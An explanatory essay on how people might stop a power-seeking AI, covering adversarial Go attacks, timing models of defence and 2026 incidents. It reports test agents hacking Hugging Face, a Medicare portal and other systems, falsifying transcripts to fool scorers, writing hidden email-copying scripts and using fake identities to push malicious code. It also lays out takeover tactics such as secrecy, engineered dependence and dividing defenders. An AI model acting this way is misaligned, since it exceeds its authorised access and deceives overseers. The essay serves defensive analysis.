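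After the developers retrained KataGo to resist the attack, the original adversary never beat it. But with further training, which took 8% of the computing power used for the defence, that adversary won 92% of games using a slight variation on the same trap. Another adversary won 91% of games with a different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason. After the developers added examples of newer attacks, another ring attack still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.

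For the second repair, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against an adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. The final KataGo could beat all the earlier adversaries. But a new adversary, not trained in those rounds, beat it 81% of the time after less than 5% as much training. It had also learned a form of the ring attack. The variations look similar to people and are no harder for them to stop, but KataGo seems to have learned to stop each one separately.

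The third repair replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which might be better at processing the whole board. A new adversary beat the resulting program 78% of the time, again with a ring attack. Since the network's design wasn't the cause, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program learns by playing against itself. Its opponent then always has the same weakness, so training does little to correct it.

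The repairs made attacks harder. The last adversary in the series won only 42% of games against the final KataGo of the arms race when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. Training that adversary took 26% as much computing power as training KataGo. An attacker without a copy to practise on would probably have done much worse. But the results give little hope that greater ability alone will remove such weaknesses, since they persisted even in a game with simple rules and few ways to attack.

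More recent work on language models has had better results. *GPT-Red* (2026) trained attackers and defenders against each other using prompt injections, which hide instructions in text that a model reads. It found that the defenders became steadily better at resisting types of injection they hadn't met in training. The improvement is an average, though, and KataGo also looked safe until someone trained a new adversary against the finished version.

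The Go results support the second claim about uneven AI, that its worst ability matters. Defenders might not have to move the fight to another domain, because they might find a weakness inside the AI's best one. Defenders who rely on AI for their own protection face a similar risk, since a system that wins nearly every test may have a flaw that a much weaker attacker can use.

### Thousands of games against the public

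The public got a chance to look for such flaws in OpenAI Five, a program that plays Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. In April 2019 the program beat OG, the reigning world champions, two games to none. OpenAI then let anyone challenge it online for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 competitive games and lost 42. One team reportedly beat it ten times in a row.

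If one team did win ten times, its players had found a weakness in the program's play that they could exploit repeatedly, rather than just getting lucky. But most challengers never won, so a weakness that a few people can exploit may not help everyone else unless they hear about it in time.

OpenAI had also chosen the game to some extent. Teams picked from 17 characters, while ordinary Dota 2 had 117 at the time. The program was superhuman in this narrower game, and nobody tested whether it would have beaten the champions at the full game. Programs like this are strongest within limits set by their developers, and an AI trying to seize power couldn't count on its opponents to accept such limits.

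Under the weakest-link rule, even a 99.4% success rate might not be enough, because an AI that had to win 100 independent contests would win all of them only 55% of the time.

### When a player can change the rules

In all of these games, both sides had to make legal moves. In a real conflict, no referee enforces rules, so a losing side can do something a game would forbid.

In February 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that some language models tampered with a chess game when they were losing to a strong chess program. Some needed a hint from the researchers, but others did it without one. Most of the attempts failed, and models have changed a great deal since then. But the experiment is a small example of an AI leaving a domain where it was weak for one where it was stronger, since the models were poor at chess and fairly good with computers.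 Defenders who plan to move a conflict to physical operations should expect an AI to look for a way to move it to a domain where the AI is stronger.

People can also change the rules. They can't beat Stockfish from an equal position, but they can switch off the computer it runs on. titotal makes this point about a rogue AI that people catch early, while it still depends on them for electricity and computers, and adds that it would have trouble stopping a missile strike on its servers by intelligence alone.

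titotal also admits that many features of the real world favour the more intelligent side, including secrets, new technology and the chance to turn opponents against one another. Nor does anyone know how large a resource advantage would be the equivalent of a queen. In chess the players agree on the handicap before the first move, whereas an AI that could wait would try to acquire more resources before it revealed itself. One of titotal's readers argued that a superintelligence would never let people find out about the fight until it was sure of winning. That would take away the defenders' chance to choose the game at all, but it would require the AI to be good at secrecy and long-term planning, and an uneven AI might be superhuman at hacking without being good at either.

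## How could an AI stop defenders from changing the domain?

An AI that wanted power might hide that a conflict was under way, which a chess program can't do with a game. Defenders who didn't know about the conflict might not move it to courts, banks or power switches in time. The AI could also delay that move by acting too fast for them to keep up, making itself too harmful to switch off, or turning them against one another.

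### The timing condition

Before defenders can answer in another domain, they have to notice the attack, work out who or what is behind it, decide what to do, and do it. Let *T* be the time from the AI's first hostile move until it makes a gain that nobody can reverse, such as building a weapon or placing copies of itself where nobody can find them. Defenders can change the domain in time only if

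detection + attribution + decision + action < *T*

Suppose these stages take 3, 2, 4 and 1 days, and the AI needs 12 days. The defenders finish after 10 days, two days before the AI. The table shows how each method could reverse that result. All the numbers are invented.

| AI's method | Detection | Attribution | Decision | Action | Defenders' total | AI needs | Who is first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
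| None | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 12 | Defenders |
| Secrecy | 8 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 15 | 12 | AI |
| Speed | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 8 | AI |
| Dependence | 3 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 14 | 12 | AI |
| Division | 3 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 14 | 12 | AI |

If the defenders had agreed beforehand who could order a shutdown, the decision might take half a day instead of four. They would then beat the fast AI by finishing in 6.5 days, and the secretive one by finishing in 11.5. An AI that was both secretive and fast would still win, because it would need only 8 days.

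Defenders don't always have to finish one stage before moving to the next. They can disconnect a machine without attribution, although a prosecution requires somebody to charge. A quick partial response can also increase *T* by forcing the AI to start again elsewhere, which gives defenders time for a slower response.

### How long people took in 2026

Several AI companies and testers found in 2026 that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. The dates give a rough idea of how long each stage takes.

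In July, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 700 agents took part, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The main attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. It began to wind down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and METR could not establish why they ended. The last action came on 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team had cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

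Hugging Face could shut the agents out, but only OpenAI could switch them off, and OpenAI didn't yet know that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its own data. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its agents, and on 20 July the two companies found they had been tracing the same stolen credentials. OpenAI stopped the tests that day. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the model that did most of the damage, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family.

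OpenAI also had chances to act before the attack. An alert on 27 June, two weeks earlier, led to the agents' unusual activity being noticed by staff, who advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded an internal service, staff found that the agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline and blocked the routes they knew about, and testing resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. In terms of the timing condition, OpenAI detected part of the problem early but lost more than three weeks between the first of these alerts and its decision to stop.

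The Australian government had a longer wait. On the morning of 19 June in Australia, still 18 June in the United States, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from documents released to parliament:

| Step | Date in Australia | Days since the breach |
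|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has recorded the breach internally | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 10 September | 83 |
| Agency staff see the email | 11 September | 84 |
| The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 15 September | 88 |
| The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 19 September | 92 |

OpenAI could have stopped the agent and Services Australia could have closed the portal, but nobody intervened while the agent was inside. OpenAI found the breach only in a later review of past runs. It told the agency it had found no sign of lasting access or of anyone's personal information being read. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay and said an inquiry would also ask why the government's own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government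 health portal* (2026).

In May, Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies during a test by Irregular, a security firm. Irregular told Google at the end of July. Google publicly confirmed the break-ins on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported them, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. In The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Google says the model stopped each time because it realised the company was real. If that is right, the model's own restraint ended the break-ins, and defenders could not rely on that against an AI that lacked such restraint.

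Defenders reacted faster in two later cases. At the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), agents began taking unsanctioned actions on 25 July, and AISI ended every run within an hour of a security alert on 28 July, according to its *Incident Report*. In October, about 40 agents began probing the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, during tests by the company Trajectory Labs, which says they ran on Gemini 4 Argon. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* reports that Epoch noticed the agents and gave them a way to write to its staff. Trajectory Labs found the problem by reading the agents' transcripts and told Epoch the next morning. The two organisations moved the tests to a copy of the site, but some agents found their way back to the real one on 23 October. Epoch later agreed to further tests with internet access, and Trajectory Labs suspended all of its tests on 2 November, according to GeekWeek's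 *Niewinny asystent?*.

| Target | First hostile action | Who could switch the agents off | When they found out | What ended the episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 19 June | OpenAI | By 12 August | No intervention at the time |
| Hugging Face | 11 July (main attack) | OpenAI | 20 July | Many runs ended, and Hugging Face cut access |
| Three companies | May | Irregular | By the end of July | The model stopped, by Google's account |
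| Software maintainers and others | 25 July | AISI | 28 July | AISI ended the runs |
| Epoch AI | 20 October | Trajectory Labs | By 21 October | Trajectory Labs suspended its tests |

None of these agents was seeking power. OpenAI describes the attack on Hugging Face as a by-product of attempts to solve the test, and METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring worked. The agents in the other cases were also trying to finish tasks that people had given them. The delays therefore show how slowly organisations can notice and respond to an AI that breaks into their systems, but they don't show that an AI could make an irreversible gain in 83 days, because none of these agents was trying to. The lack of lasting damage doesn't show that the defences were adequate either, since several episodes ended before anyone who could switch off the agents knew about them.

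A real attempt to seize power might take longer to detect, because the AI would have more reason to hide. But people would probably respond faster to an attack on hospitals than to a breach that Services Australia rated "low" in impact. We also know only about the cases that somebody found. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI classed two of the new incidents as critical but did not discover or disclose them until months later. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the attack's investigators, writing in a personal capacity, calls it "a major warning shot" and says it might be the last one.

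### Staying unnoticed

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the standard plan for a secretive AI. In a covert phase, the AI hides its abilities and pretends to cooperate while it gathers resources. It begins an overt phase only when it is strong enough not to need concealment. If the plan works, most of *T* has passed before the defenders start their first stage. An AI that needed 12 days but could spend the first 11 in hiding would leave the defenders one day for all their stages.

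The 2026 cases suggest that the covert phase wouldn't always need much skill. The Medicare breach went unnoticed for weeks, though its only known purpose was to look up figures. Some agents did try to hide what they were doing. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, trying to fool the test's scorer. Security staff rely on similar records. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI disclosed in November that another agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, although it never ran them.

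Secrecy also limits an AI, because it has to give up any gain that would attract attention and every copy has to be careful. If each of 100 copies had a 1% chance per day of making a noticeable mistake, the chance that none of them made one would be 37% over a day and less than 0.1% over a week. The agents that attacked Hugging Face exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board, which investigators could later read. The AI in Bostrom's plan is also superhuman at strategy, which an uneven AI might not be.

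But a mistake helps defenders only if they understand it. OpenAI's staff saw suspicious activity on 27 June and let the test continue. Ordinary breakdowns make such signs harder to interpret. In November, computer failures hit Microsoft, US air traffic authorities, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase. The US homeland security secretary repeated a contact's suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible, though he was 98% certain that the failures weren't cyberattacks. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigations instead pointed to causes such as a router installation and a software bug. An AI could hide sabotage among faults like these, and each false alarm might make people slower to believe a true one.

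### Acting before anyone can respond

A fast AI doesn't need to stay hidden for long. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 actions by the agents in four and a half days, most of them on a single day. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet. Even if that forecast is right, the botnet might not give an AI lasting control, but it would be much harder to undo than any of the 2026 break-ins.

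Courts are especially ill-suited to responding to a fast attack once it has begun. On 16 November, four months after the Hugging Face attack ended, California sued OpenAI over it, according to Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*. The state alleges that the company ignored earlier warnings, and OpenAI rejects the claims. The case may change how OpenAI runs its tests, but it came too late to affect the agents that carried out the attack.

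Defenders can save time by making decisions in advance. AISI needed only an hour to respond after its alert because the agents were running on its own systems and it could end the runs itself. It still lost up to three days before the alert because nobody was monitoring the test as it ran. AISI has since begun introducing monitoring that can flag or block such actions as they happen. An automatic block would cut the time spent deciding to almost nothing, but it would sometimes stop legitimate work.

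Speed also makes an AI easier to notice. In early July, OpenAI's agents were so active that an internal service failed, which led staff to the intruders. An AI can reduce the conflict between speed and secrecy by preparing slowly and then striking quickly, as in Bostrom's two phases. Defenders would then have to catch the preparations, because even a fast response to the strike might be too late. They would have more time if the AI's plan included slow physical steps, such as a truck delivery, that it couldn't speed up by acting faster on a computer network.

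### Becoming too costly to switch off

If hospitals, banks and power companies ran on an AI, switching it off would harm the people who relied on them. Suppose officials think there is a probability *p* that the AI is trying to seize power. Success would cause harm *H*, and switching it off in time would prevent that harm at a cost of *C*. On a simple calculation, they should switch it off if

*p* × *H* > *C*

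If *H* is 1,000 and *C* is 200, they should act once they are more than 20% sure. If *C* is only 20, a 2% suspicion would be enough. So an AI that people depend on can prevent action by keeping the evidence against it below a threshold, without convincing anyone that it is safe. The more people would lose without the AI, the higher that threshold is. The AI may not have to create the dependence itself, because companies adopt useful systems for their own reasons.

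Whoever decides may also bear all of the loss from a shutdown but only part of the harm from a takeover. If a company counts only 400 of the 1,000 units of harm as its own, a shutdown loss of 200 raises its threshold for shutting down from 20% to 50%. It might therefore still be waiting for more evidence when a government would consider a shutdown long overdue.

None of the 2026 cases properly tested whether an AI could stop defenders from changing the domain. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so no customers depended on it. Even so, OpenAI resumed testing two days after finding that agents had taken over one of its services. Services Australia's executives discussed the effects of closing a statistics portal before agreeing to do it, and deciding whether to shut down a payment system or a hospital network would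 be far harder.

Defenders can lower *C* before a crisis. People usually depend on a service more than on the model that provides it, so a hospital could keep an older system or a manual procedure ready and practise switching to it. If a spare system reduced the harm from a shutdown from 200 to 20, officials could act on much weaker evidence. This would fail if the spare had the same flaw as the original, or if the AI had gained control of it too. Spare capacity also costs money every year, so an organisation under pressure from competitors might neglect it until it no longer worked.

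### Dividing the defenders

An AI that couldn't move faster than its opponents might persuade some of them not to act. It could offer money to one company, secrets about its rivals to another, and military help to a government that feared its neighbours. Even a small group of allies could slow a joint decision or keep the AI's machines running after everyone else had agreed to shut them down.

The defenders in 2026 were often divided even when no AI had divided them. For four days after Hugging Face's announcement, Hugging Face and OpenAI each held part of the evidence without realising they were investigating the same attack. Google told the three companies whose systems Gemini had entered, but saw no need to tell the public. In Australia, a security official planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the Medicare breach without mutual agreement. Each of these organisations had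 its own reasons to be careful, but other possible targets learned about the danger later than they could have.

In the AISI test, an agent given a hacking challenge turned to persuasion. It created false identities and used them to press the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. Open-source projects publish their code for anyone to use, and maintainers decide which changes to accept. The maintainer caught the malicious code and refused it. The defence depended on the maintainer's judgement, because no technical barrier would reliably have stopped the agent if the maintainer had accepted the code.

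The result is encouraging, but it is one person's refusal, and a more persuasive AI or a more tired maintainer could have led to a different outcome. AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. It also can't yet say how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test, so the agent's approach may be weak evidence of how an AI would treat people it knew were real.

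How much persuasion an AI needs depends on how many people have to agree. Suppose it has a 30% chance of winning over any one of five maintainers, independently of the others. If one approval is enough to accept its code, it succeeds 83% of the time. If all five must approve, it succeeds about 0.2% of the time. But requiring unanimity helps the AI when the decision is whether to shut it down. If five officials must all agree to switch it off, it needs to win over only one of them to stay on.

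Defenders could let any one of several people stop an AI, and require all of them to agree before it restarts. This would produce more false alarms. An AI might also persuade one of these people to stop a system that was protecting the defenders, so the rule suits the machines that run an AI better than the tools that monitor it.

The AI's side could divide as well. About 1,200 agents used the message board, but only about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some of the others may have finished their runs too early to join. But a reader of the forum version of METR's findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, identified an agent that judged the activity malicious and declined to take part. Its refusal did not stop the hundreds that joined. If an agent had warned OpenAI's staff on 11 July, it could have saved them nine days.

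## Could governments cut a rogue AI off from computers, networks and power?

Testers ended several break-ins in 2026 by stopping agents that ran on the testers' own machines. That wouldn't be enough if an AI had copied itself onto computers all over the world. But every copy would still need a working computer and electricity, and would need a network to coordinate with the others. Defenders who could take these away wouldn't have to beat the AI at hacking.

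*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, examines three drastic methods, chosen because they might work worldwide and the United States might be able to use them alone at short notice. The paper assumes an extremely dangerous AI that can act in the physical world and keep running without human maintainers, so an AI with poor physical skills should be easier to stop than the one it considers.

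### Nuclear explosions in space

A nuclear warhead that explodes high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse, which creates sudden high voltages in wires and circuits. At its peak of 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse would put 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna, enough to destroy small components connected to it.

Buildings weaken the pulse. Inside a windowless building with metal siding, the field would be about a tenth as strong, so the same antenna would pick up only 50 volts. Large data centres may be especially well shielded. The pulse might do more damage to power lines, which would hurt both the AI and the people fighting it.

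Each explosion's field would be at least 75% of its peak strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering an area the size of the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Governments would have to space out the explosions to let the atmosphere recover, which might give the AI time to react.

Other nuclear powers could also mistake the operation for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the method may not be viable. He thinks defenders would probably do better to cut power to the data centre or region where the AI is running, if they know where that is.

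### Shutting down the internet

The internet has no central switch, but defenders could attack the systems that direct its traffic or the equipment that carries it.

| Method | What defenders would need to control | How an AI might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw routes | Nearly all of the largest networks, many of them outside the US | Set up routes through smaller networks |
| Disable domain names | 13 root servers, run by 12 organisations | Use numerical addresses or saved records |
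| Disconnect equipment | More than 1,000 exchange points and about 600 undersea cables | Use satellites and private cables |

Networks constantly exchange lists of the addresses they can reach. If the largest networks all withdrew their lists at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. The United States couldn't easily force foreign companies to take part, and a capable AI might find other routes.

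The domain name system translates memorable names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organisations that run its root servers have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in allied countries, so Vermeer considers disabling the system more feasible. But many computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would still work for about a day. After that, people might suffer more than the AI, which could use the numerical addresses directly.

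Vermeer thinks that disconnecting everything is physically impossible in the time available. But disabling the 10 to 20 most important exchange points and some groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. This could slow an AI's spread even if it didn't cut communication between copies. If a complete copy took up one terabyte, sending it would take 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but more than four and a half days at 20 megabits per second. A short order to an existing copy would arrive almost immediately even at the slower speed.

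None of these methods would remove the AI from computers it had already taken over. Defenders would have to find those computers while the loss of the internet disrupted their own communications, banks and emergency services.

### Sending software after the AI

The third option is to release specialised AI tools. One kind, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy itself from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue AI needed. Another, a hunter/killer AI, would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. Both would keep the conflict on computer networks, where the rogue AI might be strongest.

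A hunter/killer AI could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have only stolen capacity on scattered machines. But if developers gave the hunter/killer AI enough independence to win, they might lose control of it too.

Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than the other two options, but they remain highly speculative. He concludes that existing technical tools, even in combination, may not stop an AI that has spread worldwide. He recommends working to prevent such a crisis and agreeing in advance on coordinated responses.

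Vermeer's conclusion doesn't rule out smaller measures, such as cutting power to individual data centres, which he left out because he was looking for methods with global reach. Vermeer and Heitzenrater's *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards* rejects the idea that a superintelligence would be all but omnipotent, since it would still have to obey the laws of physics. The forum post *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* imagines a weaker opponent, an AI that flees its developers because it thinks designing its own successor would be too risky. Local shutdowns might be enough to stop such an AI if defenders acted before it had spread widely.

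### The Robot Insurgency exercises

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which RAND asked participants to respond to an imaginary attack by rogue AI agents. RAND ran it four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Each run lasted two hours and had 11 to 14 participants, who played members of the committee of senior officials that advises the US president on national security. Of the 50 participants, 33 were policy analysts and 17 were current or former government officials, 11 of whom took part in the same run.

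In the first turn, an attack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there were similar reports from around the world. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, players learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack, spread worldwide and begun taking over factories. The agents didn't communicate, and their motives were unknown.

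In every run, players wanted to shut down machines that the agents might have infected and disconnect vulnerable infrastructure. They didn't know which systems to switch off first, so they defaulted to the US government's general list of critical sectors. They also doubted that the government could carry out a large shutdown. It would need to know which machines were in use, reach the companies that made or operated them, including foreign ones, and have switches that still worked after an attack. Some players thought the switches would have to be physically built into the machines.

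Players also asked for backup systems, rules of engagement and ways to attack the agents. Suggested attacks ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. In one run, players pointed out that the agents had probably compromised ordinary telecommunications. They disagreed about asking the public to destroy dangerous machines, because people might also destroy equipment the defenders needed.

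Many players thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively once the agents had spread so far. This pessimism partly reflects the scenario, which had the agents spread worldwide before players learned what they were dealing with. The exercises are better evidence of what decision-makers would find they lacked than of whether a shutdown would work.

### Acting before the attacker is known

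Players wanted very different responses depending on who was behind the attack. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. Doing both would be very hard, so players prioritized attribution.

They also identified steps worth taking whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. An invented example shows the value of such steps. Suppose the only suspects are China and a rogue AI, and higher numbers mean better results for the defenders:

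| Response | If China attacked | If a rogue AI attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Mobilise against China | 8 | −10 |
| Work with China | −6 | 8 |
| Isolate data centres and protect infrastructure | 4 | 5 |

If officials think each suspect is equally likely, isolation has an expected value of 4.5, compared with 1 for working with China and −1 for mobilising. Isolation remains the best choice if they put the chance of a rogue AI between about 21% and 77%. They could therefore start isolating data centres at once and wait for better evidence before approaching or confronting China.

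In the scenario, attribution took a week. That seems a reasonable guess, since OpenAI needed nine days to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents.

### Threatening an AI project before it succeeds

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang consider an earlier stage, when governments still know where a dangerous AI is being built. They expect rivals to sabotage any state that comes close to gaining dominance through AI. The rivals could begin with spying and covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks and finally bomb data centres. If every state expected this, none would have much reason to seek dominance that way. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. They say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not advocating attacks, and they suggest ways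 to make it more stable, including jointly controlled off-switches.

Critics doubt the threat would be clear or credible enough. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that states would need red lines that others could monitor, the ability to sabotage a project and the will to do it. Security would also have to fall within a narrow range, strong enough to stop criminals or terrorists from stealing the AI but weak enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage the project. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that deterrence works only if the key decision-makers already believe in it, and there may always be someone who doesn't.

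Technical progress could also make deterrence temporary. Suppose a dangerous project needs 100,000 chips today and the number halves every year. After five years it would need only about 3,000, which would be easier to hide and harder to destroy. A delay could still be useful, because it would give researchers more time to make advanced AI safe. *Against racing to AGI* concedes this, and also that an unrestrained race would carry its own risk of escalation.

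MAIM is a threat aimed at governments with valuable projects in known places. If an AI had already spread across thousands of computers, bombing its original data centre would leave the other copies running, and the government that built it might be unable to recall them. Sabotage might also make failures harder to attribute, because a state whose data centre suddenly failed might blame a rival for damage done by a rogue AI.

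### Smaller switches

Defenders have narrower options that would do less harm than a nuclear pulse or a global internet shutdown, but most require knowing where the AI is running.

| Measure | Who could do it | When it would work | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the model | Its developer or a cloud provider | The AI runs on their machines | Doesn't reach copies elsewhere |
| Cut off a data centre | Its operator or a power company | Defenders know which site to target | Also stops legitimate services |
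| Use a switch built into a machine | Its owner or manufacturer | The AI can't block the switch | Many machines may not have one |
| Change to manual or backup systems | Hospitals, banks, utilities | Staff have practised and the backup is clean | Doesn't stop the AI |

Stopping the model is the fastest of these measures, and AISI did it within an hour of an alert in July 2026. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) recommends that developers prepare rapid and flexible ways to contain their systems. Such measures are most useful in the first hours, before an AI has found other computers to run on.

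Built-in switches would be more useful against infected robots or vehicles. A switch that works over a network would be quick, but an AI that took control of it could shut down machines the defenders needed. One that works only by hand would be much harder to hack but slow to use. If 1,000 crews could each visit four sites a day, they would need five days to reach 20,000 sites. In two of the RAND exercises, players also raised security and civil rights concerns about governments requiring switches in large numbers of products.

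Manual backups make officials less afraid to use the other measures, and would also be useful after an ordinary cyberattack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends resilience as a strategy for the United States whether AI progress turns out to be fast or slow.

There is little public evidence that any government has built the shutdown system the RAND players wanted, one with a list of machines, working switches and a tested plan. A secret programme might exist, but it would still need help from the private companies that own much of the equipment.

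### A line between Washington and Beijing

Players in all four exercises also wanted a private channel to China for discussing a rogue AI, and the US and Chinese governments have since agreed to set one up. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials on 20 September 2026 and left restrictions on chip exports out of the proposal. Less than a week later, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, both governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and further talks in or by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The main difference is that the American one uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the Chinese one uses "AI".

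The announcements left out most of the details. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the channel had no start date, and that neither government had said which incidents would justify using it or what information they would share. In November Bessent said the two countries were establishing a direct channel for prompt warnings, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still didn't cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

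In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology analyst Paul Triolo says that each country would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. A government can't warn another about an escape it hasn't heard of. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they report it. Triolo suggests that an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country could trigger an alert. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A threshold that high might delay the warning until an AI had already spread.

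The channel could help with attribution, but a simple denial would be weak evidence, because China would probably deny an attack even if it was guilty. Suppose US officials think China and a rogue AI are equally likely to be responsible, and China then sends technical evidence that a rogue AI did it. If China could provide such evidence 80% of the time when innocent and fake it 20% of the time when guilty, officials should raise their estimate of the chance that a rogue AI was responsible from 50% to 80%. In the invented example, this would be just enough to make working with China the best choice.

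After Trump and Xi met again in November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks mentioned it. Even if both governments kept to the agreement, it would cover only their own use of AI in war, so they would still need a plan for an AI that neither controlled. They would also need a way to check that a warning was genuine, because an AI that had broken into their communications might forge one.

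## Does an AI become easier to attack as it acquires assets?

A rogue AI hiding on unknown computers would be hard to shut down, but it wouldn't govern anyone. To turn hacking into power, it would need money, servers, companies that can sign contracts, people who do physical work, and eventually machines or territory. Each of these has an address, an owner or a jurisdiction. Acquiring them would make the AI stronger, but it would also give defenders more targets, often outside the computer networks where the AI is hardest to beat.

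### What an AI would have to hold

| Asset | What could give it away | What defenders could do | How the AI could protect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Payment records, exchange into ordinary currency | Freeze accounts, seize the keys | Spread it across accounts and countries |
| Servers | Internet addresses, power use, large file transfers | Disconnect, seize or quietly monitor them | Use small machines that nobody checks |
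| Companies | Registration papers, bank accounts, tax returns | Freeze assets, remove directors | Put other people's names on the papers |
| Human helpers | Payments, messages, travel | Warn, arrest or recruit them | Conceal that their employer is an AI |
| Factories, robots, land | Satellite images, deliveries, power lines | Cut off supplies, occupy or bomb the site | Hire guards, build among civilians |

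An AI might steal money almost anywhere, but it has to spend it with somebody. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests that cloud companies, online financial services and freelance work platforms could check who their customers are, or whether they are human. The AI could pay a person to pass the check on its behalf, but defenders could then look for that person.

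An AI can't currently own property in its own name, but a company it controls could own property for it. The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that software could control an American company that had no human members. Hiding behind a company has also become easier in one respect, because in March 2025 the US Treasury stopped requiring companies formed in the United States to report their real owners. But a court could freeze a company's bank account on evidence of fraud without deciding whether an AI was running the company.

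Defenders may gain more by using an asset than by destroying it. They could find other servers by secretly monitoring one, and a helper who changes sides could report the AI's orders. They could also study a captured copy of the AI. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) recommends keeping a machine without network connections for studying rogue AI in realistic conditions.

The same work argues that defenders' usual means of pressure, including sanctions, legal liability and even force, may stop working once an AI can copy itself, manipulate information and secure its own computers or energy. This is more convincing for sanctions than for force. An AI with its own power station might not need a bank, but it couldn't hide or move the power station. Force would still fail if the AI had too many sites to attack, or if attacking them would kill too many people.

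### Seizing cryptocurrency

Cryptocurrency is probably the first asset a skilled hacker would acquire. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that an escaped AI could copy North Korea's hackers, who have stolen billions in cryptocurrency, and later hack robots to get a physical foothold. Investigators can trace bitcoin payments, but to take the coins they need the private key, a secret number that authorises payments.

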